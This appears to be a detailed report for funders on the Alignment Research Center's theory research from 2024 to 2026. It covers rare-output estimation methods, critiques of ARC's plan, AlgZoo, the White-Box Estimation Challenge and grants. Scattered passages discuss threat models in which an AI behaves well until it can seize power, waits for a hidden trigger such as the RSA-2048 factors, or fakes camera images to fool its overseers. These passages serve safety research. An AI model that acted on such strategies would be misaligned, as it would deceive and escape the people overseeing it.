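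Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a model outputs a token whenever the input contains a certain word, and only then, and one in a million random inputs contains that word. If researchers put the word in half of the inputs, about half of the runs would produce the token. The word would be 500,000 times more common than in random inputs, so they would divide by 500,000 to recover the rate of one in a million.

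The difficulty is knowing which inputs to make more common. One of Wu and Hilton's methods measured how much each input token tended to raise the target's score, then favored the tokens that raised it, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and tending toward higher scores, so it could find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

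ARC's theory inspired a third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It runs the model on ordinary random inputs, without searching for ones that produce the target, and records the model's internal activity just before the final scores. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand records give a million combinations. It estimates the target token's probability as the share of combinations that would give that token the highest score. This treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, so the estimate can be wrong however many combinations there are.

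The last method, a simple baseline, fitted a roughly bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton gave each estimate a penalty of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate, so the penalty depends only on the ratio between them. A perfect estimate has a penalty of 0, one that is ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7. Penalizing low estimates more makes sense if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The penalty for an estimate of zero would be infinite, and the methods often returned zero, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's answers with a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities.

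Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than giving the same well-chosen number for every token. The importance sampling method that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

David Matolcsi, an ARC researcher who had contributed to the theory behind the project, later called this a negative result for ARC's methods. His assessment seems right, and the gap might have been larger. ARC acknowledged in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* that more advanced sampling methods already existed and might have done better than the two it tried. It hadn't implemented them because it was more interested in methods like QLD.

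Wu and Hilton were interested in QLD because importance sampling needs to find inputs that trigger the rare output, so it fails when they are too hard to find, as with the hash function. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is also essentially adversarial training, which developers can already do. QLD could offer something new in both cases. But nobody had deliberately hidden a behavior in these models, so the experiment doesn't show that QLD would do better when someone has.

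The setting also differed greatly from the danger ARC had in mind. Every input token was independent of the others, unlike in real text, and a company worried about one particular token could simply block it. A catastrophe would more likely involve a long series of actions.

Even so, ARC published the experiment's code, so an outsider could rerun the comparison or enter a new method without accepting ARC's view of what counts as a good explanation. The theory program hadn't offered funders that kind of test before.

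### A second look at the result

Parulekar and Liu (2026), two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, used the same models, inputs and true probabilities in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, but objected to adjusting a method's estimates before scoring them. That adjustment requires knowing the true probabilities, which the method is supposed to find. They designed a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

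ARC's method, QLD, looks better when the estimates are compared without the adjustment. Unadjusted importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and it did better when underestimates were penalized very heavily.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced their own method, which reaches a rare event in stages. If one state in ten gets part of the way to the target, and one in ten of those gets a step further, six steps lead to an event with a probability of one in a million. Like QLD, the method works on the model's internal activity. When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, it beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model.

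A funder who read only the 2024 paper would therefore have underrated QLD. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may well prefer a method that errs on the high side. But the results still cover only single tokens from tiny models, and a method that regularly overestimates isn't the accurate, principled estimator ARC was looking for.

Other researchers have moved on to more realistic outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer if people asked it the same question repeatedly. According to Parulekar and Liu, the team steers the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, collects that version's answers and reweights them to match the original. This is importance sampling again, so more researchers have taken up the problem ARC posed than the kind of solution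 it preferred.

### Surprise and coincidence

While Wu and Hilton measured estimates, others at ARC tried to define what makes an explanation good. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024) describes ARC's research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, which uses proofs to guarantee how a program will behave. ARC proposed scoring an explanation by how much surprise it removes, minus any surprise in the explanation itself.

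A small circuit with four yes-or-no inputs might output 1 for all 16 possible combinations. If each output were a coin flip, that would be as surprising as 16 heads in a row, or 16 bits of surprise. Suppose someone notices that the last gate outputs 1 whenever either of the two signals entering it is 1, and that these signals are always opposites. The output then has to be 1, so none of the original surprise is left. But the wiring is itself a little surprising. If one random circuit in 32 would have it, that adds 5 bits, so the total falls from 16 to 5. A list of all 16 outputs would also leave nothing to explain, but the list takes 16 bits, so the total would stay at 16.

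This gives a way to compare two explanations, but it doesn't help find one. It also assumes that a good explanation exists, an assumption ARC turned into a separate conjecture in early 2025.

Suppose a circuit with 20 yes-or-no inputs and five outputs never outputs five zeros. Its inputs have about a million possible combinations. If the outputs were random, each combination would give five zeros one time in 32, and the chance that none did would be less than one in 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. Anyone would suspect a reason, perhaps that the circuit always sets the last output to 1. According to the informal "no-coincidence principle," something this unlikely always happens for a reason. Hilton explained that the reason could be a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

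ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture makes this precise for a similar property. ARC conjectures that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a short hint, and either accepts or rejects the circuit. The program must accept every circuit that has the property when given a suitable hint, and reject almost all random circuits whatever the hint.

If the conjecture is false, some circuits behave in an extremely unlikely way for no reason that anyone could state briefly and check, and a neural network might do the same. The conjecture was useful to funders because mathematicians outside ARC could work on it. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists a later paper by John Dunbar that tests the idea on wide neural networks. A proof would show that the hints exist but wouldn't give ARC a way to find them.

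### A former researcher's case against the plan

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its plan. He then wrote three posts, with ARC's support, about the obstacles it faced. He put the full plan's chance of success at roughly 0% and reported that his colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20%. He thought the team was very capable and might well discover a useful technique anyway, much as interpretability researchers had done without any grand plan.

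Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. The full explanation involves American politics, and nobody expects to find that in the network, so ARC has to accept some facts as given. But if it also accepted "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a plain fact about the training data, it would have explained away the behavior it was worried about. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts to accept as given.

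A related problem was how to allocate computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has never connected them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. A program searching for the best explanation might therefore use all its computation rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model hasn't learned, and never reach the part of the network used to plan a deception. ARC wanted the explanation to include everything the model had learned and no more, but Matolcsi never worked out what that meant in practice.

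Explanations also have to account for the world outside the model. If an AI answers questions by searching the web, its success depends partly on what is on the web. Other explanations depend on someone's goals. Most people expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to fill the shelves, and couldn't explain it in more detail. ARC would need to allow some explanations like this. But "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" fits a theft with a faked picture as well as an honest defense of the vault.

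Another objection was practical. ARC planned to build its explanation while the model was being trained, starting from the first stage. If a company was only refining an old model, it would be too late to do this. Matolcsi thought ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

ARC's researchers already expected mechanistic anomaly detection to raise some false alarms. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi (2025) wrote that he thought they would be constant, perhaps occurring whenever a robber used a slightly different kind of drill.

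ARC answered that tampering is fragile. If an AI has faked the pictures from two cameras and someone deletes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. Deleting half of an honest defense might let the thief succeed, but both cameras would still show the same thing. Matolcsi liked this idea and thought people should test it. But he didn't see what it had to do with heuristic explanations, and he pointed to a case where it fails. If the robber tampers with the cameras, an honest AI has to defend both. Deleting half of its actions would leave one camera undefended, and the pictures would differ even though the AI had done nothing wrong.

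He also doubted that the method would catch a model that behaves well only until it can seize power. Such a model always does whatever helps it gain power in the long run, so when it attacks, it is arguably acting for the same reason as when it behaved well.

His post on rare outputs, *Low Probability Estimation*, gives an example of how much an estimate can depend on facts outside the model. Suppose an AI does something catastrophic only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three will occur together about once in 125 billion prompts. If the same prompts tend to have all three, the rate could be as high as one in 5,000. The true rate depends on the people who write prompts, so it can't be determined by studying the network.

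A scheming AI could also choose a signal that no test would include. In an earlier example of Christiano's, the AI behaves until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The right factors have almost no chance of appearing in any test inputs that people can describe in advance. Even a perfect estimate of the danger would therefore be too small for training against it to have any effect. ARC agreed that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

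He thought the most serious problem was that nobody knew how to make the estimates. To be useful, a method would have to answer questions like how often ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least a hundred words ending in a death threat. ARC's results so far were QLD and a theorem about a toy problem.

The RSA-2048 example is a problem for a plan that has to work in the worst case, but a method that caught every less carefully hidden danger would still be extremely valuable. The problem of facts without explanations is a much stronger objection, because it arises in any model trained on real data.

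### The critique under ARC's overview

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, had already written a long critique of Hilton's overview of ARC's research. The overview has a diagram with heuristic explanations at the bottom, supporting anomaly detection and the estimation of rare outputs, which support ELK and alignment. Vaintrob thought heuristic arguments were worth studying but saw no evidence that they belonged at the bottom. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple computer programs, which a physicist can find interesting without sharing that hope.

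He also wanted ARC to study real networks more. For instance, an image model has to produce the random-looking texture of a cat's fur, and he thought ARC should at least have a guess about which parts of that computation to treat as independent. He expected good mathematics to come from studying cases like this.

Hilton called it probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began, and admitted that his reply didn't fully answer it. He was comfortable defending the general search for a mathematical kind of explanation, but was less attached to ARC's more detailed ideas about what form it should take. He thought ARC had spent too much time on the most specific of those ideas.

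He also argued that interpretability had so far done little to beat simple baselines at practical tasks. Vaintrob replied that by this standard, Darwin's theory wouldn't have counted as progress until someone used it to breed better crops. The standard was also awkward for ARC, because QLD had just performed worse than importance sampling.

Vaintrob later took back part of his criticism in *steelmanning heuristic arguments* (Vaintrob, 2025). He had seen logic and statistics as separate subjects that ARC was trying to force together, but a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle changed his mind. If a circuit does something very unlikely, the reason may be a logical fact about its wiring, a statistical tendency of its parts or a mixture of the two, so a theory of such reasons would need both. He still expected cryptography to defeat the most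 ambitious versions, because a secret key can hide the reason for a circuit's behavior. He also thought ARC's results weren't yet exciting enough to show that the field was productive.

These two critics had far better access than any funder. Vaintrob spent months trying to understand the central idea and later decided he had missed a basic part of it. Matolcsi volunteered to write up ARC's plans for the public but kept putting it off because he couldn't describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. A program officer with a few days to review a grant would have had little chance of understanding the work better, and outside experts might have misunderstood the plan and still given a funder a confident opinion of it.

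### ARC's replies to Matolcsi

Hilton agreed that the plan was "incredibly daunting and ambitious," but he thought a formal theory of heuristic arguments would very likely be useful for something if ARC could develop it and convincingly apply it to neural networks. His argument didn't depend on anomaly detection or rare outputs, which he regarded as trial applications that ARC might revise.

Matolcsi answered that even this smaller goal would require dealing with facts that have no explanation inside the model. After talking to others, Hilton decided Matolcsi was basically right, because any model dangerous enough to matter will have learned from real data. He still expected the problem to be easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but agreed that ARC should do some work on both in parallel.

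In the meantime, ARC was avoiding the problem by studying networks trained on purely mathematical tasks. When Matolcsi left, one of its main projects was to explain small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and to calculate their accuracy without running them. Everything about such a network can in principle be explained. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by a method that worked on several different tasks of this kind.

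Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC. He thought ARC now had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions, and that these "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" answers would help it succeed or fail faster. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some logical facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, as things it couldn't explain. It now aims to explain everything about any system that consists only of computation. It also aims to predict how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than playing out a series of games would.

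It also no longer expects to choose which facts deserve an explanation. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of about the same size, covering the structure the network acquired in training. The explanation would leave unimportant details to the estimator, which could work them out with more computing time. This is part of ARC's attempt to match or beat random sampling, announced in *Competing with sampling*.

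Christiano wanted to learn the simplest facts about the outside world that would account for the model's performance. This method could accept a simple fact such as "Obama follows Barack" but shouldn't accept "This model always behaves well," which is about as complicated as the model itself. He felt fairly good about this idea but said it wasn't ARC's main focus and that ARC could test it only after explaining networks in purely computational settings.

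Christiano's reply answers the objection about dividing up effort by removing the need to divide it. He acknowledged that this meant promising much more. It also moves most of the difficulty to the first step, which is better for funders because they can see whether that step works. If ARC can't explain a small network that only does arithmetic, it can't attribute the failure to the complexity of the world. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

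A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), not speaking for the whole organization, has since warned that much of what ARC now considers central is missing from both Hilton's overview and Matolcsi's posts. A funder who rejected ARC in 2025 because of those posts would have been judging a plan that ARC was about to change substantially.

### The grants

The known grants from this period are small. In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $197,000 for ARC, about a tenth of the theory program's direct costs that year. It had recommended $2,179,000 in late 2022.

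The earlier grant was for an organization that also housed the evaluations team, so the drop doesn't necessarily reflect a loss of confidence. METR, which was by then much larger than ARC, got $204,000 in the same 2024 round, only slightly more than ARC. The fund did give more to another group doing fairly theoretical work. Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in neural networks during training, got $343,000.

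ARC isn't on the fund's lists of recommended organizations for 2025 or 2026. There is no public record of whether ARC applied, so its absence doesn't show that the fund rejected it. ARC had $3.3 million at the end of 2024 and may not have needed to apply.

These grants were also a very small share of ARC's funding. ARC raised $5.2 million in 2024, some of it probably for evaluations before METR left. Even if the $197,000 arrived that year, it was less than 4% of the total.

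Open Philanthropy lists no grant to ARC after 2022. One critic thought the foundation had stopped funding many of the field's best researchers, but saw ARC as a different case. The critic said ARC and METR had mostly been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money because of a conflict of interest involving Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy researcher who co-wrote the ELK report, and guessed that both organizations could have got funding otherwise. This account is second-hand, and the foundation did make two grants to ARC in 2022. But if it's right, the lack of later listed grants reflects ARC's choice at least as much as the foundation's opinion of the theory.

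The foundation was interested in the subject. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend, and one of its 21 listed topics was "white-box estimation of rare misbehavior." White-box methods use a model's internals, as QLD does, so the topic was very close to ARC's research. Other groups could also apply, and ARC may not have.

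## Mid-2025 to late 2026: beating random sampling and Christiano's return

By mid-2025, ARC had conjectured that good explanations exist, but its own method had been outperformed in an experiment and a former colleague had raised several objections. That year ARC narrowed the theory program's goal to estimating properties of a neural network from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC had wanted such estimates since 2022 but, as it admitted in *Competing with sampling*, had no benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough.

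Outsiders had also found the older work hard to connect to anything testable. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, eregis (2025) recalled that ELK made sense as philosophy but was difficult to translate into experiments on current models. The new goal has a numerical benchmark to measure progress against.

### The number to beat

Suppose someone estimates a network's accuracy by running it on n random inputs. The expected squared error of the estimate is the variance of a single run divided by n. If the network is right 95.3% of the time, that variance is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045.

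| Random runs | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00045 | 2.1 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.0000045 | 0.21 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000045 | 0.021 percentage points |

With random sampling, each extra digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs. A method that used only as much computing as 100 runs would match sampling if it was typically off by about 2 points. If it was typically off by 0.2 points, it would be as accurate as 10,000 runs.

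Sampling does worst on rare events, which is why the goal matters for safety. ARC gives the example of a program that classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who understood the network well enough to know that the conditions were independent could multiply their probabilities to get one in 10¹⁸. Estimating each probability separately takes about three million runs in total, while waiting for all three conditions to occur together takes about 10¹⁸ runs, or roughly 30,000 years at a million runs a second.

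The saving depends on the conditions really being independent, which was Matolcsi's worry about untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts.

ARC still hoped to train models against such estimates, now with a scheme in two opposing parts. One searches for kinds of input that make a catastrophe more likely, and the other adjusts the model to make a catastrophe less likely. A separate AI system judges which outputs are catastrophic. With sampling, a catastrophe that never appears in the samples has no effect on training. An estimate calculated from the weights would change slightly whenever the weights did, so developers could train the model to lower the estimate without ever having seen a catastrophe.

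The scheme still fails if the model is capable enough to fool the system that judges it. ARC has left that problem to mechanistic anomaly detection, which is mostly on hold. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, wrote in 2026 that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work and didn't think any of his colleagues could either.

### What ARC will accept as an estimate

ARC wants "mechanistic" methods, which work out a network's behavior from its structure. ARC has no exact definition of the term, but Winer's rule of thumb is never to assume that unchecked inputs will give similar results to checked ones.

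If a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 in each of a hundred random trials, sampling gives an estimated average output of 1. If a mechanistic analysis had estimated an average of 0, the trials would correct that estimate for only those hundred cases out of 2¹⁰⁰, leaving it almost exactly 0. This seems unreasonable, and the mechanistic estimate is probably wrong here. ARC's answer is that if the circuit does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimate should change once the method is given that explanation. The method doesn't extrapolate from samples because a deceptive model could also behave perfectly in a hundred trials.

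ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for every kind of network, there is a mechanistic method that does at least as well as sampling on any computing budget, if it is given a suitable explanation about as long as the network or shorter.

To see why ARC finds this plausible, suppose that only the first ten of the circuit's inputs matter, and that its outputs for the 1,024 combinations of those ten are as good as random. An explanation can show that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, but someone still has to check the 1,024 cases. With 1,024 runs, the method checks each case once and gets the exact answer, while sampling repeats some cases and misses others. With 512 runs, it checks half the cases and assumes that the rest average one half. Its expected squared error is then about 0.00012, against 0.00049 for sampling. Because this improvement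 is not dramatic, ARC promises only to match sampling in general. It expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

To rule out explanations that simply state the answer, ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions. People also have to be able to find the explanation, so in the practical version of the principle, a second program tracks the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it, in about the same time. That would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. A computer would have to be able to use the explanation, but nobody would need to understand it.

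One reason to watch the training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. If someone did this to a finished network, analyzing its weights would be hopeless. Vaintrob's worry about secret keys is similar. Winer's answer is to record the structure as training creates it, so ARC would need AI companies' cooperation as well as donors' money.

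### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC began with random problems, which have no hidden structure to explain. By late 2025 it had a method that competed with sampling at estimating how often a random point falls on the right side of many random planes. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer random network outputs all zeros.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) then turned to deeper networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of neural network, with weights set at random. Each unit in a layer multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is negative, the unit outputs zero. Given the weights of a particular network, the researchers' method estimates its average output over random inputs without running the network.

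The method is an improved form of cumulant propagation, ARC's best attempt from 2022, applied to the network layer by layer. It tracks how units vary together in groups up to a chosen size. Larger groups require more computation but give more accurate answers in wide networks.

In a random network, the covariance of two different units shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single unit stays about the same size. An approximation that works well for the covariance therefore leaves an error in the variance that extra width doesn't remove. The researchers calculated terms like this variance more exactly and made one further correction. As their theory had predicted, when they removed both changes, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

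Wu and colleagues proved that the method can reach a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling in networks of fixed depth and width n, provided the network is wide enough and the accuracy target is demanding enough. With a width of 1,000 and a target that would take a million random runs, sampling needs about 10¹² steps per layer and the new method about 10⁹. Those figures ignore constant factors, which could be large. The proof covers units whose outputs are polynomials, which differ from those in the team's experiments, though the team believes it could extend the result to those as well.

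In practice, the method's advantage shrank quickly with depth. At a width of 256, its best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time, and most of the running time of the team's programs goes to steps that make up only a small share of the operations.

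The researchers also returned to rare outputs, the task on which ARC's method had done worse than importance sampling in 2024. They estimated how often a unit in a four-layer random network would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For probabilities around one in 570,000, their typical error was under 30%. With the same computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about one in 5,700. The method also beat three other techniques down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times below that level. This result is much better than the one from 2024, but the earlier test used trained language models rather than random networks.

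In another experiment, the team trained a small network to imitate a random one, using only calculated estimates. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The researchers suggested this might be because their method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training moves the weights away from random.

This is the main limit on what the paper means for safety, because a random network hasn't learned anything and so has no knowledge to elicit and no plan to hide. ARC is betting that it can start with random networks and adapt its methods at each step of training. By late 2025, it had got furthest with a network that has one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last set of weights. Cumulant propagation isn't reliable there, because the largest effects may come from the large groups of units that the method leaves out. ARC had part of a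 replacement, but acknowledged that it might be slower than sampling in practice.

### A network with 432 parameters

Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks, as test cases for efforts to understand neural networks completely. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each learned a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

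One of the networks has ten parameters, reads two numbers and gets the answer wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC calculated that rate very closely in a handful of operations by working out the geometry of the inputs on which the network fails. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. ARC couldn't repeat this for longer lists because the number of cases grows exponentially. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, it used approximate symmetries to treat similar cases together, and roughly matched sampling.

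The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers one at a time, updates 16 internal values after each, and then picks a position. It is right 95.3% of the time, the figure used in the table above. An explanation in ARC's sense would have to estimate this accuracy from the parameters, with an error no larger than that of sampling with the same amount of computing. For the computing used by 10,000 runs, the error could be at most about 0.2 percentage points. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and checking the method on many noisy copies.

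ARC made some headway, finding that one internal value roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. A third tracks how far the latest number falls short of the maximum, and two more track the same comparison with one earlier number left out.

Leaving numbers out is a sensible way to do this task. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 7, the second-largest number, while leaving out the 3 or the 7 still gives 9. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is right 99% of the time, with 22 internal values instead of 16.

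But that doesn't explain the trained network. Most of its other 11 values depend on many others at once, and ARC couldn't match most of the network to the hand-built version. It also couldn't account for the errors in its approximations, which grow as the values become more complex. ARC therefore has no estimate of the accuracy that competes with sampling, and would consider one a major research breakthrough. After returning to ARC, Christiano described explaining these models as a huge milestone still ahead.

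A donor could reasonably find this alarming, since a trillion-parameter model is more than two billion times larger. ARC thinks that nobody will fully understand enormous models before they can understand one this small, and that the field has avoided small models. It also regards the analysis by hand as a warm-up, because it eventually wants computers to find the explanations.

### The white-box challenge

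For its next contest, ARC went back to random networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC invited the public to improve on its methods, and was very confident that somebody could. It organized the contest with the competition platform AIcrowd and opened a practice round on May 28, 2026.

Contestants write a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer. AIcrowd scores programs on their squared error and gives a bonus for using less than the full computing budget. Programs may use sampling. ARC said it wanted the best method to win, but strongly expected the best possible method to use no sampling.

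| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $100,000 |

The organizers added the Phase 1 money later and announced it in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). In each phase, 80% of the prize money is for the best scores and 20% for the best algorithmic idea. The total of $150,000 is a little over half of what ARC awarded in the ELK contest and a hundred times what it paid for the matrix completion problems. ARC's announcement doesn't name a sponsor, so the money may have come from ARC's own funds or from a donor.

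Sampling with carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones did best in Phase 1. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, who finished 133rd of 311 entrants, described public write-ups from several teams that used this method. Doubling an input to one of these networks doubles its output, so the difficult part is averaging over directions. The teams used 66,048 directions spread very evenly around a sphere. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reported a squared error about 2.7 times lower than ordinary sampling's on the 50 public networks, and a score 4.2 times better after the bonus for saving computation.

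Methods closer to ARC's fell behind. One team tested the limits of the standard formulas by replacing every approximation in them with the true value, which contestants normally can't know. Even then, the formulas would have placed only about fifth, so ARC's side probably would have needed a new idea to win Phase 1, rather than a better version of the known formulas.

The write-ups also show how someone can improve a score without understanding the network. Two teams separately found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 made the answer roughly three times better, and nobody could explain why. ARC presumably had this in mind when it set aside money for ideas as well as scores.

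ARC had hoped contestants would use language models, because it wanted to learn whether AI could make progress on its problems when there was a clear number to improve. In nearly all the later write-ups, AI agents had run most of the experiments under a person's direction, and one contestant produced an 82-page report without ever opening a code editor.

The contest needed less subjective judging than the ELK contest, but people found ways around the measurements. The organizers removed two entries whose scores were a thousand times better than any published technique could explain. Another participant found an error in the software that counts operations, which roughly doubled the number of operations an entry could use. The participant reported the error and flagged their own score as invalid. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned any computation that its software couldn't count.

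AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the organizers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's could compete better. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error is at most proportional to the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power of the largest group size the method tracks. Phase 2 makes that ratio eight times smaller, so if the largest group size is three, the conjectured limit on the error falls by a factor of 512.

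That is a fair choice for a contest meant to improve ARC's methods, but it makes the contest a weaker test of whether they beat sampling in general. A Phase 2 win for a formula would show funders that such methods can win on networks chosen partly to suit them, while another win for sampling would be harder for ARC to dismiss.

Phase 2 closed on October 17. A participant's post on the contest forum gives November 15 as the date for announcing the winners, but there is no known announcement of the final results.

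### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC while the contest was running. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he would spend most of the next six months on ARC's research and that Hilton would remain vice president of research. He estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing safety methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and called ARC the most promising single backup plan.

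He argued that researchers should prepare the backup now because there may be little time later. If existing methods fail, he expects other safety work to provide months or years of extra time rather than decades, and expects people to spend much of it dealing with immediate threats. AI could help with the research, but people might not be able to check its ideas quickly enough to rely on them.

ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If someone simulates billiard balls and finds that they gather on one side of the table, people can eventually work out why, and their analysis will agree with the simulation. Christiano thinks the same is true of neural networks, though they are far more complicated. He can currently measure how many random math problems GPT-5.6 solves, but he can't predict the number by analyzing how the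 model works. He thinks the first bet is very likely to succeed.

The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them, all by hand. Developers now find much more complex behavior through gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains a network. Christiano hopes that gradient descent could find the explanations too, if researchers knew how to set up the search. He gives this less than a 50% chance.

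The history of mathematics is weaker evidence for the second bet than it seems, because mathematicians choose what to work on and tend to remember patterns that someone managed to explain. Gradient descent doesn't favor behavior that is easy to explain. ARC has so far failed to explain the 432-parameter network, although training a network that small takes very little computing. This seems to count against the bet but can't settle it, because ARC's claim is about an automated search that it doesn't yet know how to build, and the failed analysis was done mostly by hand.

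Winer acknowledges that ARC has no complete list of the kinds of structure a network can contain and no settled way to describe them. He wrote that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag."

Christiano also acknowledged a good argument for spending the time and money elsewhere. He thinks that existing methods could probably work up to superhuman AI, but that companies may not apply them well enough to prevent a takeover. In that case, work on applying them better would help more than a new theory. He still chose ARC, partly because he thinks other people in AI safety undervalue this kind of research. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the overall risk slightly.

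Christiano wrote that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months (between about February and August 2027). In 2023 Xu had been thinking in terms of five years. Christiano didn't say which result would persuade him to stop, but the AlgZoo models are an obvious test. If ARC still can't match sampling on any of the larger ones by August 2027, a funder would have good reason to ask why it should continue.

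### Who pays for it now

The British government has paid for at least part of this work through the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Wu and colleagues thank the project for funding ARC's research on random networks but don't give the amount. Two of the researchers also had US support. Wilson Wu held a National Science Foundation fellowship, and Winer acknowledged a Department of Energy grant and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

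The paper describes the British money as funding "for this work," so it was apparently for a particular line of research, unlike most of ARC's earlier grants. The institute was also well placed to judge the results. Geoffrey Irving, who has served as its chief scientist, commented on a draft. ARC had produced a fully proved theorem and code that anyone could run, which is much more than Open Philanthropy had to evaluate in March 2022.

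ARC must have had other income, because at its 2024 rate of spending its savings would have run out around the middle of 2026, yet it has continued its research, organized a contest and begun hiring. No grants from Open Philanthropy or SFF are listed for these two years, so private donors or other institutions presumably covered much of the cost. ARC's tax return for 2025 should show how much it raised that year, though probably not from whom.

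ARC will probably need more funding. Christiano expects it to grow rapidly and plans to hire more researchers in the coming months. At the pay ARC advertised in 2022, five more researchers could cost up to $2 million a year. He is also looking for a chief of staff, whose job would include helping with funding, and an engineer to automate as much of ARC's research as possible with AI. If AI agents do more of the work, running them could take up a large part of ARC's budget.

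AI companies and the foundations connected to them are obvious sources of that money, but Christiano's other roles make seeking it from them awkward. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls his former employer, OpenAI. If ARC applied to the foundation for a grant, he would lead the applicant and help govern the donor. He also works one day a week for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI companies' models. ARC's plan also requires access to a model while a company is training it, so ARC might want that access from OpenAI as well as money.

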